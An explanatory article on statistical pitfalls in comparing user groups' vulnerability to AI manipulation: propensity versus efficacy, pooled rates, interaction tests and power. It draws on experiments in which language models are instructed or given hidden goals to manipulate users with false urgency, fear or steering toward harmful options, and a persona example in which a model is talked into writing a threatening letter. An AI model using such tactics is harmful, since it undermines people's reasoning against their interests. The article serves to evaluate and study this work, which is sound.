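# Comparing how vulnerable different groups of users are to AI manipulation: statistical errors and how to avoid them

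## What does it mean for one group of users to be more vulnerable?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can change what people believe and do. Evaluators who measure this influence often split their results by user group, meaning real people who share a trait such as country, age band or level of education, and some report that one group is more vulnerable than another. Others compare results across personas, which are written descriptions of a user that they give to a model. In either case, evaluators who find a gap between two groups or personas have to decide whether it comes from a real difference between them, from chance or from the design of the test. That decision depends on what "more vulnerable" means, and the phrase covers at least three claims that need different evidence.

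### Persuasion, manipulation, propensity and efficacy

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, by fair means or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining the person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which reports a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, makes this distinction. It describes rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeding only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. It describes manipulation as exploiting biases or misrepresenting information so that proper scrutiny never takes place. The manipulative tactics it lists include appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency.

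Suppose a chatbot recommends a sleeping aid. It persuades if it explains how well the product works and what the side effects are, but it manipulates if it falsely tells a tired user that the offer ends in ten minutes, even if the user buys nothing. Akbulut and colleagues call the wrong done by the attempt itself "process harm", and the damage that follows when the attempt succeeds and works against the person's interest "outcome harm". *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the same study, describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, which makes the outcome part of the definition. A comparison of groups can easily find a gap in one kind of harm and none in the other.

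Two measurements correspond to the two harms. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how far its attempts change what people believe or do. The evidence so far suggests that propensity does not predict efficacy, although counting tactics in transcripts costs far less than recruiting people. In the public policy experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions called for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when the instructions gave it only a covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed participants' beliefs or actions.

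Efficacy figures also don't show why participants changed their minds. A participant may have heard a false promise, a good argument or both during the conversation, and either could have persuaded her. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Most of the human evidence on "vulnerability to manipulation" has this limit, so a group that changes its views more may simply have responded to better reasons.

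### Two kinds of study

Randomized experiments on people measure efficacy directly. Researchers record each participant's beliefs, then randomly assign participants to talk to the persuasive AI or to enter the control condition, the arm without that AI. Afterwards they record beliefs again, and sometimes an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. Because assignment is random, the two arms should differ only in exposure to the persuasive AI, apart from chance differences between participants.

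The meaning of the result depends on what the control participants do instead of talking to the AI. In the Google DeepMind study, they turned over cards with written arguments that favoured one side. The measured effect is therefore the difference between having a conversation and reading slanted text, which may be much smaller than the difference between having a conversation and reading nothing.

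The other kind of study needs no human participants. An evaluator writes personas, such as a 75-year-old widower and a 30-year-old accountant. She can put a persona's description into the prompt of the model under test, which then answers as if to that person. Or she can have a second language model play the person as a simulated user, so that the model under test receives only the messages. A judge model, which is a language model that scores transcripts, then marks where manipulative tactics occur. These tests are suited to measuring propensity, because they record the model's own behaviour. They are much less informative about efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues argue that a manipulation attempt succeeds only when a human changes their view, and that a test with simulated users is limited by how realistic the simulation is.

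### Three claims in one phrase

"Older users are more vulnerable" may mean that the model manipulates older users more often. This is a gap in the model's propensity to manipulate, and it can exist even if older users are as hard to sway as anyone else.

It may instead mean that the same attempt works better on older users, which is a gap in efficacy. In a free conversation, the attempt isn't the same for everyone, because the model adapts to each person. A larger change of mind among older users can therefore come from the users, from the tactics the model used on them, or from both. Akbulut and colleagues raise this problem when comparing their results across subject areas, where they cannot separate differences in the model's behaviour from differences in participants' receptiveness. It applies equally to comparisons between groups of people. One way to avoid it is to show every participant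 the same fixed message.

In the remaining sense, a group is more vulnerable if users who present themselves as its members can more easily talk the model into wrongdoing. This has little to do with harm to the user. Suppose an evaluator asks a model, under several personas, to write a letter that frightens a tenant into giving up a deposit. The model writes the letter in 30 of 100 conversations with a persona who says she is a retired landlady, and in 10 of 100 with a persona who says he is a student. The victim is the tenant, but a summary that reads "the model is less safe with older users" wrongly suggests that older users are the ones in danger. The result is about the model's resistance to its users, and the remedy is for its developer to change how it trains the model to refuse.

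Gaps in propensity and in efficacy can also cancel out. Suppose we compare two invented groups and measure harm as the number of points, on a 0-to-100 scale, by which manipulation moves the average user's belief.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with a manipulation attempt (propensity) | 40% | 10% |
| Shift in belief that one attempt causes | 5 points | 20 points |
| Average shift per conversation | 0.40 × 5 = 2 points | 0.10 × 20 = 2 points |

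The multiplication assumes that each such conversation contains one attempt and that conversations without one cause no harm. Under these assumptions, outcome harm is equal because group A encounters more attempts, while each attempt affects group B more. An evaluator who counts tactics in transcripts will report that group A is four times worse off. One who shows everyone the same manipulative script will report that group B is four times as vulnerable. One who lets both groups talk freely to the model and compares the average shifts will find no difference. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things and should be reported differently.

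The practical consequences also differ. For group A, the developer should find out why the model attempts to manipulate these users more often. For group B, the developer should not be reassured much by a low number of attempts, because each attempt does so much damage.

### Why evaluators compare groups

The most obvious reason to compare groups of users is to protect any who are at greater risk. Developers can then add safeguards where they are most useful, and regulators know where to look for harm. Comparisons can also expose targeted manipulation, since training can teach a model to manipulate only the few users who are susceptible to it.

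Another reason is legal. Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act, in the 2024 text published by the Council of the European Union, prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities of a person or specific group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The prohibition applies where the exploitation has the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. This wording is still current. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended Article 5 to add prohibitions on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images and on child sexual abuse material, but left point (b) unchanged.

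The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* split the provision into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or socio-economic situation;
- the exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour;
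- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must connect the exploitation, the distortion and the harm. The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they are the fullest official account of how the Commission interprets the article.

On that reading, the article covers fewer groups than researchers compare. The Commission limits point (b) to vulnerable groups defined by age, disability or socio-economic situation. A gap between supporters of two political parties therefore cannot support a case under it, and neither can a gap between countries alone. Education is harder to place because the article does not name it. A low level of schooling would presumably have to count as part of a social or economic situation, for which the preamble's examples are extreme poverty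 and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. Article 5(1)(a) still protects people outside the listed groups, since it prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques against anyone, again on condition of significant harm.

The article also doesn't match any single sense of "more vulnerable". The European Commission describes the protected groups as less able, in principle, to recognise or resist manipulative practices, which is a claim about efficacy. The verb "exploits" describes what the system does, which concerns propensity. If a model uses one tactic on everyone and the tactic happens to work better on older people, the text doesn't make clear whether the model exploits their age. It could well count as exploitation, because intent to cause harm is not necessary and the Commission takes exploitation to mean objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way.

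The Commission also says that harm which would be minor for most people may count as significant for children, the elderly or people with disabilities. No measure of belief change captures this, because two groups can shift by the same number of points even if one is harmed far more.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action. It is not yet known what statistical evidence a regulator or court would accept for a difference between groups.

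### Effects, differences in effects, and chance

A little notation keeps the claims apart. Write Y for the outcome, for instance the number of points by which a participant's belief moves towards the side that the AI argues for. The AI arm consists of the participants who talk to the AI, and the control arm of those in the control condition. The effect in group g is

E(g) = (mean of Y in the AI arm) − (mean of Y in the control arm), with both means taken within group g.

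For two groups A and B, the difference in effects is

D = E(A) − E(B).

Statisticians call D an interaction. Suppose group A moves by 13 points on average in the AI arm and by 8 in the control arm, while group B moves by 9 and 6. Then E(A) is 13 − 8 = 5 points, E(B) is 9 − 6 = 3 points, and D is 5 − 3 = 2 points. Some researchers use a ratio instead of subtracting. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, report odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in one arm by the odds in the other.

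Randomization supports E(A) and E(B) more fully than it supports D. Participants are assigned to the AI at random, so we can attribute the 5 points to it. But age is not assigned at random, so if the effect is larger among older participants, the reason may be their age, their schooling, or how often they have used a chatbot before.

All these figures come from a sample, and another sample would give different ones. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study. Suppose that group A has 200 people in each arm, and that individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is roughly how far a typical participant lies from the average. The standard error of each arm's mean is 20 divided by the square root of 200, or about 1.41 points. The effect is the difference between the two means, so its standard error is the square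 root of 1.41² + 1.41², or about 2 points.

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. With an estimated effect of 5 points and a standard error of 2, that gives 1.1 to 8.9 points. If the researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of them would contain the true effect. The study is therefore compatible with either a small or a rather large effect in group A.

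If the AI had no effect in group A, chance would still produce some gap between the arms. A gap of 5 points or more, in either direction, would occur in about 1.2% of such studies, so the p-value is 0.012. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the AI has no effect, and it does not measure how large the effect is. With 20,000 people in each arm, for example, the standard error would fall to 0.2 points, and a gap of half a point would have the same p-value.

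A claim that one group is more vulnerable than another rests on D's own standard error, confidence interval and p-value. These account only for chance. If the control cards are more persuasive to group B than to group A, or if a persona's wording changes more than the trait under study, the resulting error will recur in every repetition, and recruiting more participants will not remove it.

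## Does a gap in outcomes show a gap in vulnerability?

Even without a chatbot, people differ in how readily they sign petitions, give money away or change their minds after reading a few arguments. A group's outcome rate therefore combines its ordinary habits with the AI's effect. To separate the two, researchers have to compare the AI arm with the control arm within each group.

Suppose researchers take two groups, randomly assign half of each to a persuasive chatbot and the other half to the control condition, and count the participants who change their minds.

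| | Control arm | AI arm | Both arms pooled | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 50% | 45% | 10 points |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 25% | 10 points |

The chatbot raises the share of people who change their minds by 10 percentage points in each group, from 40% to 50% in group A and from 20% to 30% in group B. (The two effects would not be exactly equal on another scale, such as odds ratios.) Group A still looks far easier to sway when both arms are pooled, because 45% of its members change their minds, compared with 25% of group B. Leaving out the control arm doesn't help, because the AI arms alone are also 20 points apart.

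A significance test won't reveal the mistake. The usual test for such counts, the chi-squared test, compares them with the counts we would expect if group and outcome were unrelated. With 1,000 people in each group, 450 change their minds in one group and 250 in the other, while the expected count is 350 in each. The test statistic is about 88, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test correctly shows that the rates differ, but the difference in effects, D, is zero.

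Pooling can also hide a real difference. If the AI raises group A's rate from 30% to 60% and leaves group B's at 45%, the pooled rate is 45% in both groups, although only group A responds to the AI at all. Both examples follow from one formula:

gap in pooled rates = gap in the control arm + s × D,

where s is the share of participants who meet the AI, assumed to be the same in both groups. In the first example the formula gives 20 + ½ × 0 = 20 points, and in the second −15 + ½ × 30 = 0.

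### Google DeepMind's experiments

Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation is a real example of this problem because it reports both effects of the AI and differences between countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each participant worked on one subject: public policy, finance or health.

In the policy task, the researchers assigned each participant one of three policies under debate in their country. In the finance task, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and said which of two supplements they preferred. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

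About a third of the participants in each task talked to the model with manipulative instructions, about a third talked to the version with only a covert goal, and the rest read the control cards. The researchers then recorded four outcomes:

- **Strengthened belief:** a participant who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of a 0-to-100 scale.
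- **Flipped belief:** a participant who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.
- **In-principle commitment:** the participant agreed to sign a petition, or asked to consult a financial or health adviser.
- **Monetary commitment:** the participant gave up some bonus money for a donation or a supplement trial, or staked some on the chosen investment strategy.

The researchers report the effects as odds ratios. In the policy task, for example, 409 of 1,218 control participants (34%) were willing to sign the petition, compared with 481 of 1,193 (40%) who talked to the model with manipulative instructions. The odds are the number who agreed divided by the number who did not, or 0.506 and 0.676, and their ratio is 1.34. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The full results, with 95% confidence intervals and all three countries merged, are:

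| Outcome | Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model with only a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Public policy | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| | Finance | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| | Health | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Flipped belief | Public policy | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| | Finance | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| | Health | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
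| In-principle commitment | Public policy | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| | Finance | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| | Health | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Monetary commitment | Public policy | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| | Finance | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| | Health | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The AI changed beliefs most in finance and least in health, where the model given only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. In the policy task, the AI made people more willing to sign a petition but did not clearly increase donations. In finance, it led more people to stake their bonus but had no clear effect on requests for advice. These results come from an artificial setting, and King warns that behaviour there does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

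The health results also show how much depends on the control condition. The researchers found the cards unusually persuasive in health, perhaps because the cards were presented as reviews from a focus group. Converting the published counts for strengthened belief into percentages shows what the researchers would have found by comparing subjects on outcome rates alone.

| | Cards | Model told to manipulate | All three arms pooled | Effect of that model |
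|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 58% | 59% | 55% | 1 point |
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 53% | 9 points |
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 36% | 32 points |

The effects show that people are easiest to sway on finance and hardest on health, the reverse of the order the pooled rates give. The researchers avoided relying on the pooled rates because their odds ratios compare each AI arm with the cards for the same subject.

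### What the comparison of countries measured

For countries, the researchers instead used chi-squared tests to check whether each of the four outcomes was independent of country in each of the three subjects. All 12 tests rejected independence. After correction for multiple testing, 22 of the 24 follow-up comparisons between India and either the UK or the US were significant. The UK and the US differed from each other less often, and 7 of the 12 comparisons between them in the researchers' table were not significant. In their text, the researchers give this figure as 9 of 14, apparently by mistake, but more than half are non-significant on either count.

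For these tests, the researchers merged the arms, apparently including the participants who only read cards. They justify this by saying the arms were about equally distributed. An equal distribution prevents a country from scoring higher merely because more of its participants met the AI, but it doesn't remove differences that exist without the AI. Even if the researchers had merged only the two AI arms, they would still have compared outcome rates.

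To see how little a merged rate reveals about vulnerability, suppose that the share of participants who sign a petition is 12 points higher in India than in the UK (an invented figure). About two thirds of participants met the AI, so s is ⅔, and at least three explanations fit:

- The gap is 12 points in the control arm, and the AI has the same effect in both countries.
- There is no gap in the control arm, and the AI's effect is 18 points larger in India.
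- The gap is 20 points in the control arm, and the AI's effect is 12 points smaller in India.

The reported pattern gives some reason to take the first and third explanations seriously. In both policy and health, Indian participants made more in-principle and monetary commitments than the others, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. If the AI had simply persuaded them more, we would expect their beliefs to have moved more too. A greater general willingness to sign, donate or seek advice would fit the pattern better, but this is a guess without each country's control rates.

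The tasks also differed between countries, as well as the participants. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers. Americans discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and facial recognition by the police. Britons discussed tax on private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition. The bonus in the policy task was $3, £3 or ₹180, which differ in value at market exchange rates and in what they buy locally. In the finance task, the stable fund gained about 8% in a good year for American and British participants but about 12% for Indians. Americans and Britons read in the instructions that they could lose half of the money they staked, while Indians read that they could lose "part or all" of it, although the payout table showed a loss of half for everyone.

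Even the scoring rule for strengthened belief can produce a gap between countries. A participant who starts at 90 has to move only 5 points to count as strengthened, while one who starts at 50 has to move 25. A country whose participants begin with firmer opinions could therefore show more strengthened beliefs in every arm.

Calculating the AI's effect separately in each country would remove any influence these differences have equally on every arm, but it would not show whether a difference in effects came from the people or the materials. A chatbot may find better arguments about gig workers than about high-speed rail, regardless of the audience. The comparison between the US and the UK is cleaner for facial recognition, because participants in both countries considered the same proposal and read similar cards.

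Readers could calculate the separate effects if they had the number of participants in each combination of country, arm and outcome. They can't recover those numbers from the study, because its published tables give counts by arm with the countries merged, and its chart by country merges the arms. According to King, Google DeepMind has released everything needed to run the same kind of study. Those materials don't include the participants' answers, but the researchers say they aim to release their data too.

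The finding does show that people in the three countries, given materials adapted to each country, changed their beliefs and made commitments at different rates, and chance is a poor explanation for most of those gaps. The researchers sensibly conclude that evaluators should test for manipulation wherever a system may be deployed, because results from one place may not hold in another. A developer who tested only British users could not assume that the same share of Indian users would stake their bonus after talking to the model. But the tests don't show that the AI had a larger effect on Indians than on Britons or Americans, so they don't justify calling any of the three groups more vulnerable.

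### Significant in one group but not in the other

Researchers can also go wrong after calculating the effect in each group correctly. Suppose a chatbot shifts belief by 8 points in group A and 5 points in group B, with a standard error of 3 points for each estimate. The effect is significant in group A (p = 0.008) but not in group B (p = 0.10). Researchers might wrongly report from these results that the chatbot manipulates group A but not group B.

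The effects differ by only 3 points. The standard error of that difference is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.2 points, which is larger than the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.3 to 11.3 points, and the p-value is 0.48, so this study gives almost no reason to think that the groups differ. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned against this error in 2006, noting that the difference between a significant and a non-significant result may not itself be significant.

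The error is easy to make because chance often produces a significant result in only one group, even when both are equally vulnerable. Suppose the true effect is 6.5 points in both groups, again with a standard error of 3. Each group then has about a 58% chance of a significant result, so the chance that exactly one reaches significance is 2 × 0.58 × 0.42, or about 49%. In almost half of such studies, an evaluator could wrongly declare one group vulnerable and the other safe.

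Unequal group sizes make the problem worse. If the estimated effect is 6 points in both groups, with a standard error of 2 in the larger group and 4 in the smaller, only the larger group's effect is significant. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the smaller group needs no protection, though it may be a minority she most wants to protect.

Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is also an unreliable substitute for testing the difference. Suppose the effects are 10 and 1 points, each with a standard error of 3. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 4.1 to 15.9 and from −4.9 to 6.9, but the difference of 9 points has a standard error of 4.2 and is significant (p = 0.03).

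DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) handled a comparison of this kind correctly in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Each of their 2,144 American participants held a belief about economic policy that conflicted with what most academic economists think, and discussed it with ChatGPT over three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the chatbot was biased against their party, while others saw a blank screen. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so the difference between these groups measures the effect of the warning.

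On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The warning appeared to have a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the difference between the two effects directly and obtained a p-value of 0.40. Their data therefore don't support a claim that the parties differ, though a modest difference could still exist.

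They were similarly cautious about differences between topics. The warning seemed to reduce persuasion on four of the six topics and to do almost nothing on the other two, but no test for a difference between topics was significant. They also noted that people who hold one mistaken belief may differ from people who hold another, so a gap between topics could come from the topic or from the people who discussed it. The comparison of countries that debated different policies has the same problem.

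### Testing the difference directly

The standard way to test a difference in effects is a regression that includes a group-by-arm term. For two groups and two arms, it is

Y = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × G + b₃ × (AI × G) + error.

Y is a participant's outcome. AI is 1 for participants in the AI arm and 0 for those in the control arm, and G is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. The product AI × G is therefore 1 only for members of group A who met the AI. The coefficients have these meanings:

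- b₀ is the average outcome in group B's control arm.
- b₁ is the effect of the AI in group B.
- b₂ is the gap between the groups in the control arm, A minus B.
- b₃ is the effect in group A minus the effect in group B, which is D.

For the two groups at the start of this section, the rates without and with the AI were 40% and 50% in group A and 20% and 30% in group B, so b₀ is 20, b₁ is 10, b₂ is 20 and b₃ is 0. The large b₂ is the difference between the groups without the AI, and only b₃ bears on whether one group is more vulnerable to it. For the groups with effects of 8 and 5 points, b₃ is 3 with a standard error of 4.2, the same as when we subtracted by hand.

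When the model includes the product term, b₁ is the effect of the AI in the group coded 0, though readers often take it for the average effect over everyone. If the analyst swaps the codes, b₁ becomes the effect in the other group, and the estimate of D changes sign but not size.

Under this formula, an analyst who leaves out the arm and regresses the outcome on the group alone gets a coefficient on G of b₂ + s × b₃. This is the pooled gap from earlier, and a larger sample will not separate its two parts.

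A study with three countries and three arms needs four product terms. With the UK and the cards as reference categories, the model has one term for each pairing of the US or India with one of the two AI arms. Analysts can test all four together to check whether the AI's effects vary by country. If they do, the individual terms show where. For yes-or-no outcomes such as signing a petition, analysts often use logistic regression, in which each product term corresponds to a ratio of two odds ratios.

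Suppose Indian participants have more years of schooling than British ones, and an analyst wants to know whether the AI's effect differs between Indians and Britons with the same schooling. Adding only schooling to the regression accounts for its relationship with the outcome, but still assumes that the AI has the same effect at every level of schooling. The analyst also has to add the product of schooling and the AI variable. Otherwise, if the AI affects educated people differently, that difference can appear as a difference between the countries.

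## How many participants does a subgroup comparison need?

Testing D directly avoids the errors described above but can still miss a real difference if the sample is too small. Researchers usually recruit enough people to measure the AI's overall effect, and a sample of that size is rarely enough to compare its effects on two groups.

### Why a difference needs more people than an effect

Suppose N people take part, half of them in the AI arm and half in the control arm, and the outcome has a standard deviation of s in both. Each arm's mean comes from N/2 people, so the standard error of the overall effect is

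√(s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2)) = 2s/√N.

Now divide the participants into two groups of equal size. D depends on four means, one for each group in each arm, and each mean comes from only N/4 people. Its standard error is

√(4 × s²/(N/4)) = 4s/√N,

which is twice as large. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so halving it takes four times as many people. A difference in effects that is as large as the overall effect therefore needs 4 times the sample. If the difference is only half as large as the overall effect, the standard error has to halve once more, which takes 16 times the sample. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, made this argument and suggested half the overall effect as a reasonable guess for a typical difference.

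The sample also depends on power, the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, which requires the true value to lie 2.8 standard errors from zero. (An estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and 80% of estimates do so if the true value is 0.84 standard errors higher still.)

Suppose researchers measure belief after the conversation on a 0-to-100 scale, with s = 25. To detect an overall effect of 10 points, they need a standard error of 10/2.8, or about 3.6 points, and so about 196 people. The same calculation for D gives:

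| What the researchers want to detect | Standard error | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effect of 10 points | 50/√N | 196 |
| Difference of 10 points between equal halves (effects of 15 and 5) | 100/√N | 780 |
| Difference of 5 points between equal halves (effects of 12.5 and 7.5) | 100/√N | 3,140 |
| Difference of 5 points, with one group a tenth of the sample | 167/√N | 8,700 |

The last row uses the general formula for a group that makes up a share p of the sample, 2s/√(N × p(1 − p)). Unequal groups need more people because the estimate of the smaller group's effect is less precise.

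Medical statisticians reached similar figures earlier. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) found that a trial with 80% power to detect the overall effect had only 29% power to detect an equally large difference in effect between subgroups. Raising that power to 80% required four times as many participants.

The multiplier of 16 depends on how large the difference between groups is relative to the average effect. In a 2023 follow-up with the same title, Gelman noted that if the treatment works in one group and does nothing in the other, the difference is twice the average effect and detecting it takes no extra people. In the example above, if the effects were 20 and 0 points, the original 196 people would be enough. If the effect is only partly reduced in one group, the comparison still takes many more people. The statistics blog Data Colada gives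 the example of a 100-person study that finds an effect. A follow-up testing whether the effect is 70% smaller under another condition needs 800 people to have the same power, because 4/0.7² is about 8.

Even a large experiment can be too small to compare subgroups. In the policy task of Google DeepMind's study, the model told to manipulate raised the share of people willing to sign the petition by 6.7 percentage points. If each arm had the same mix of countries as the whole study, the difference in effects between India and the UK would have a standard error of about 5 points. The study would then have had 80% power only for differences of about 14 points or more, about twice the overall effect.

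### What a small study reports when it finds something

Suppose researchers recruit 196 people, enough to detect the overall effect of 10 points, and compare two equal-sized groups whose true effects differ by 5 points. The standard error of D is 100/√196, or about 7.1 points, so power is about 11%, and roughly nine in ten such studies will miss the difference.

The one study in ten that finds a significant difference will exaggerate it. To be significant, an estimate must lie at least 1.96 × 7.1 = 14 points from zero, which is nearly three times the true difference. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this an error of magnitude. In an error of sign, a significant estimate has the wrong direction, so researchers label the less vulnerable group as the more vulnerable one. The table shows how often each error occurs with 196 people in two equal groups.

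| True difference | Chance of a significant result | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average size of a significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 34% | 16.7 points |
| 5 points | 11% | 4% | 17.4 points |
| 10 points | 29% | 0.1% | 18.5 points |
| 20 points | 80% | almost none | 22.5 points |

The average statistically significant estimate barely changes as the true difference grows from 1 to 10 points, so an evaluator who finds a significant 17-point difference in such a study learns very little about the true difference. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%.

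To make this calculation for a finished study, researchers need to base a plausible value for the true difference on other evidence, because the study's own significant estimate is likely to be inflated. Gelman and Carlin illustrate this with a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on birth ratios suggested that the true difference was well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction and would overstate the difference about eightfold on average.

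Lakens et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that calculating these two error rates helps little with designing studies or interpreting results, though it can be useful in teaching. They prefer to report the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have reached significance, or to correct the estimate for inflation. Lakens (2025) notes that Gelman himself has said the calculations have mainly rhetorical value. The disagreement matters little here, because the critical effect size in the example is the 14 points calculated above, and it gives the same reason to distrust a significant result.

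### What two experiments on manipulation could have detected

A study that finds no significant difference between groups may have had too little power. To check, readers should choose a difference large enough to matter and ask whether the study could have detected it. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* warns against using the difference the study observed. Two experiments on manipulative AI show how much a study's power depends on its design.

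*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third agent had the same goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. Each of the six combinations of decision type and agent had between 37 and 41 people.

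Each participant worked through three scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. They rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Sabour and colleagues counted how often a participant's favourite changed to a harmful option, including changes from one harmful option to another.

| | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with strategies |
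|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent in financial decisions, but the four outcomes in the detailed results add up to 100% only if that figure is 28.3%. The manipulative agents raised the rate of harmful changes by about 30 percentage points, which is strong evidence that they influenced these hypothetical choices. The list of strategies made little difference to that rate.

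Now suppose an analyst uses the study to ask whether Chinese speakers are more vulnerable than English speakers. Language is a favourable case, because it divides the sample almost in half. The answer also depends on how similar each person's three answers are. If they are unrelated, the study has 699 independent answers. If each person responds the same way every time, it has only 233. The smallest differences in effects that the study had 80% power to detect are approximately:

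| Comparison | Unrelated answers | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| One manipulative agent with the neutral agent, financial decisions | 34 points | 60 points |
| Both manipulative agents with the neutral agent, financial decisions | 29 points | 51 points |
| Both manipulative agents with the neutral agent, averaged over both kinds of decision | 19 points | 33 points |

Even in the best case, the agents' effect would have to be around 40 points in one language group and 20 in the other for the comparison to detect a difference. Smaller groups have too few people to compare. For example, only two of the 40 people who received neutral financial advice had stopped their education at high school.

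Sabour and colleagues ran a power calculation in advance and found that they needed 246 answers for each kind of decision. Because each person would give three answers, they concluded that 164 people in total would be enough. This treats three answers from one person like one answer each from three people, although someone who is wary in one scenario is probably wary in the next. Evaluators make the same mistake when they count repeated conversations with one persona as separate users.

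The study's claims about vulnerable individuals are therefore weak. Lower self-esteem predicted more harmful changes in financial decisions (p = 0.03), but the regression has no interaction term between self-esteem and AI arm, so the result describes participants in all three arms together, including those who received honest advice. Sabour and colleagues also suggest that unemployed people made more harmful financial choices (p = 0.08), but that result rests on 14 people whose work status was "other".

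Their comparison of financial and emotional decisions has a similar weakness. Across all arms, harmful changes were 17 points more common in financial decisions, which they interpret as greater susceptibility. But the gap was already 15.5 points with the neutral agent. The manipulative agent increased harmful changes by 33.1 points in financial decisions and 29.5 in emotional ones. That difference of 3.6 points has a 95% confidence interval of about −13 to 20, even if we treat all answers as unrelated.

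*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) used a more efficient design. Each of the 120 participants completed twelve tasks, some with neutral AI responses and others with responses that appealed to authority, urgency, popular opinion or the common good. Everyone therefore served as their own control. A "behavioral vulnerability index" from 0 to 1 combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction. It averaged 0.22 with neutral responses, compared with 0.58 for appeals to authority, 0.53 for urgency, 0.49 for popular opinion and 0.46 for the common good.

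Asif and colleagues report no comparison of user groups, but we can estimate how large a difference their study could have detected. If the ±0.13 they report beside the authority average is a standard deviation, and a person's scores under authority and neutral responses are unrelated, the study had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.09 between two groups of 60. However, their main significance test implies a standard deviation of about 0.29 after allowing for differences between people, which raises the detectable difference to about 0.21. The same test implies that the type of response explains about 19% of the relevant variation, not the 41% they report, so these figures need checking against the data.

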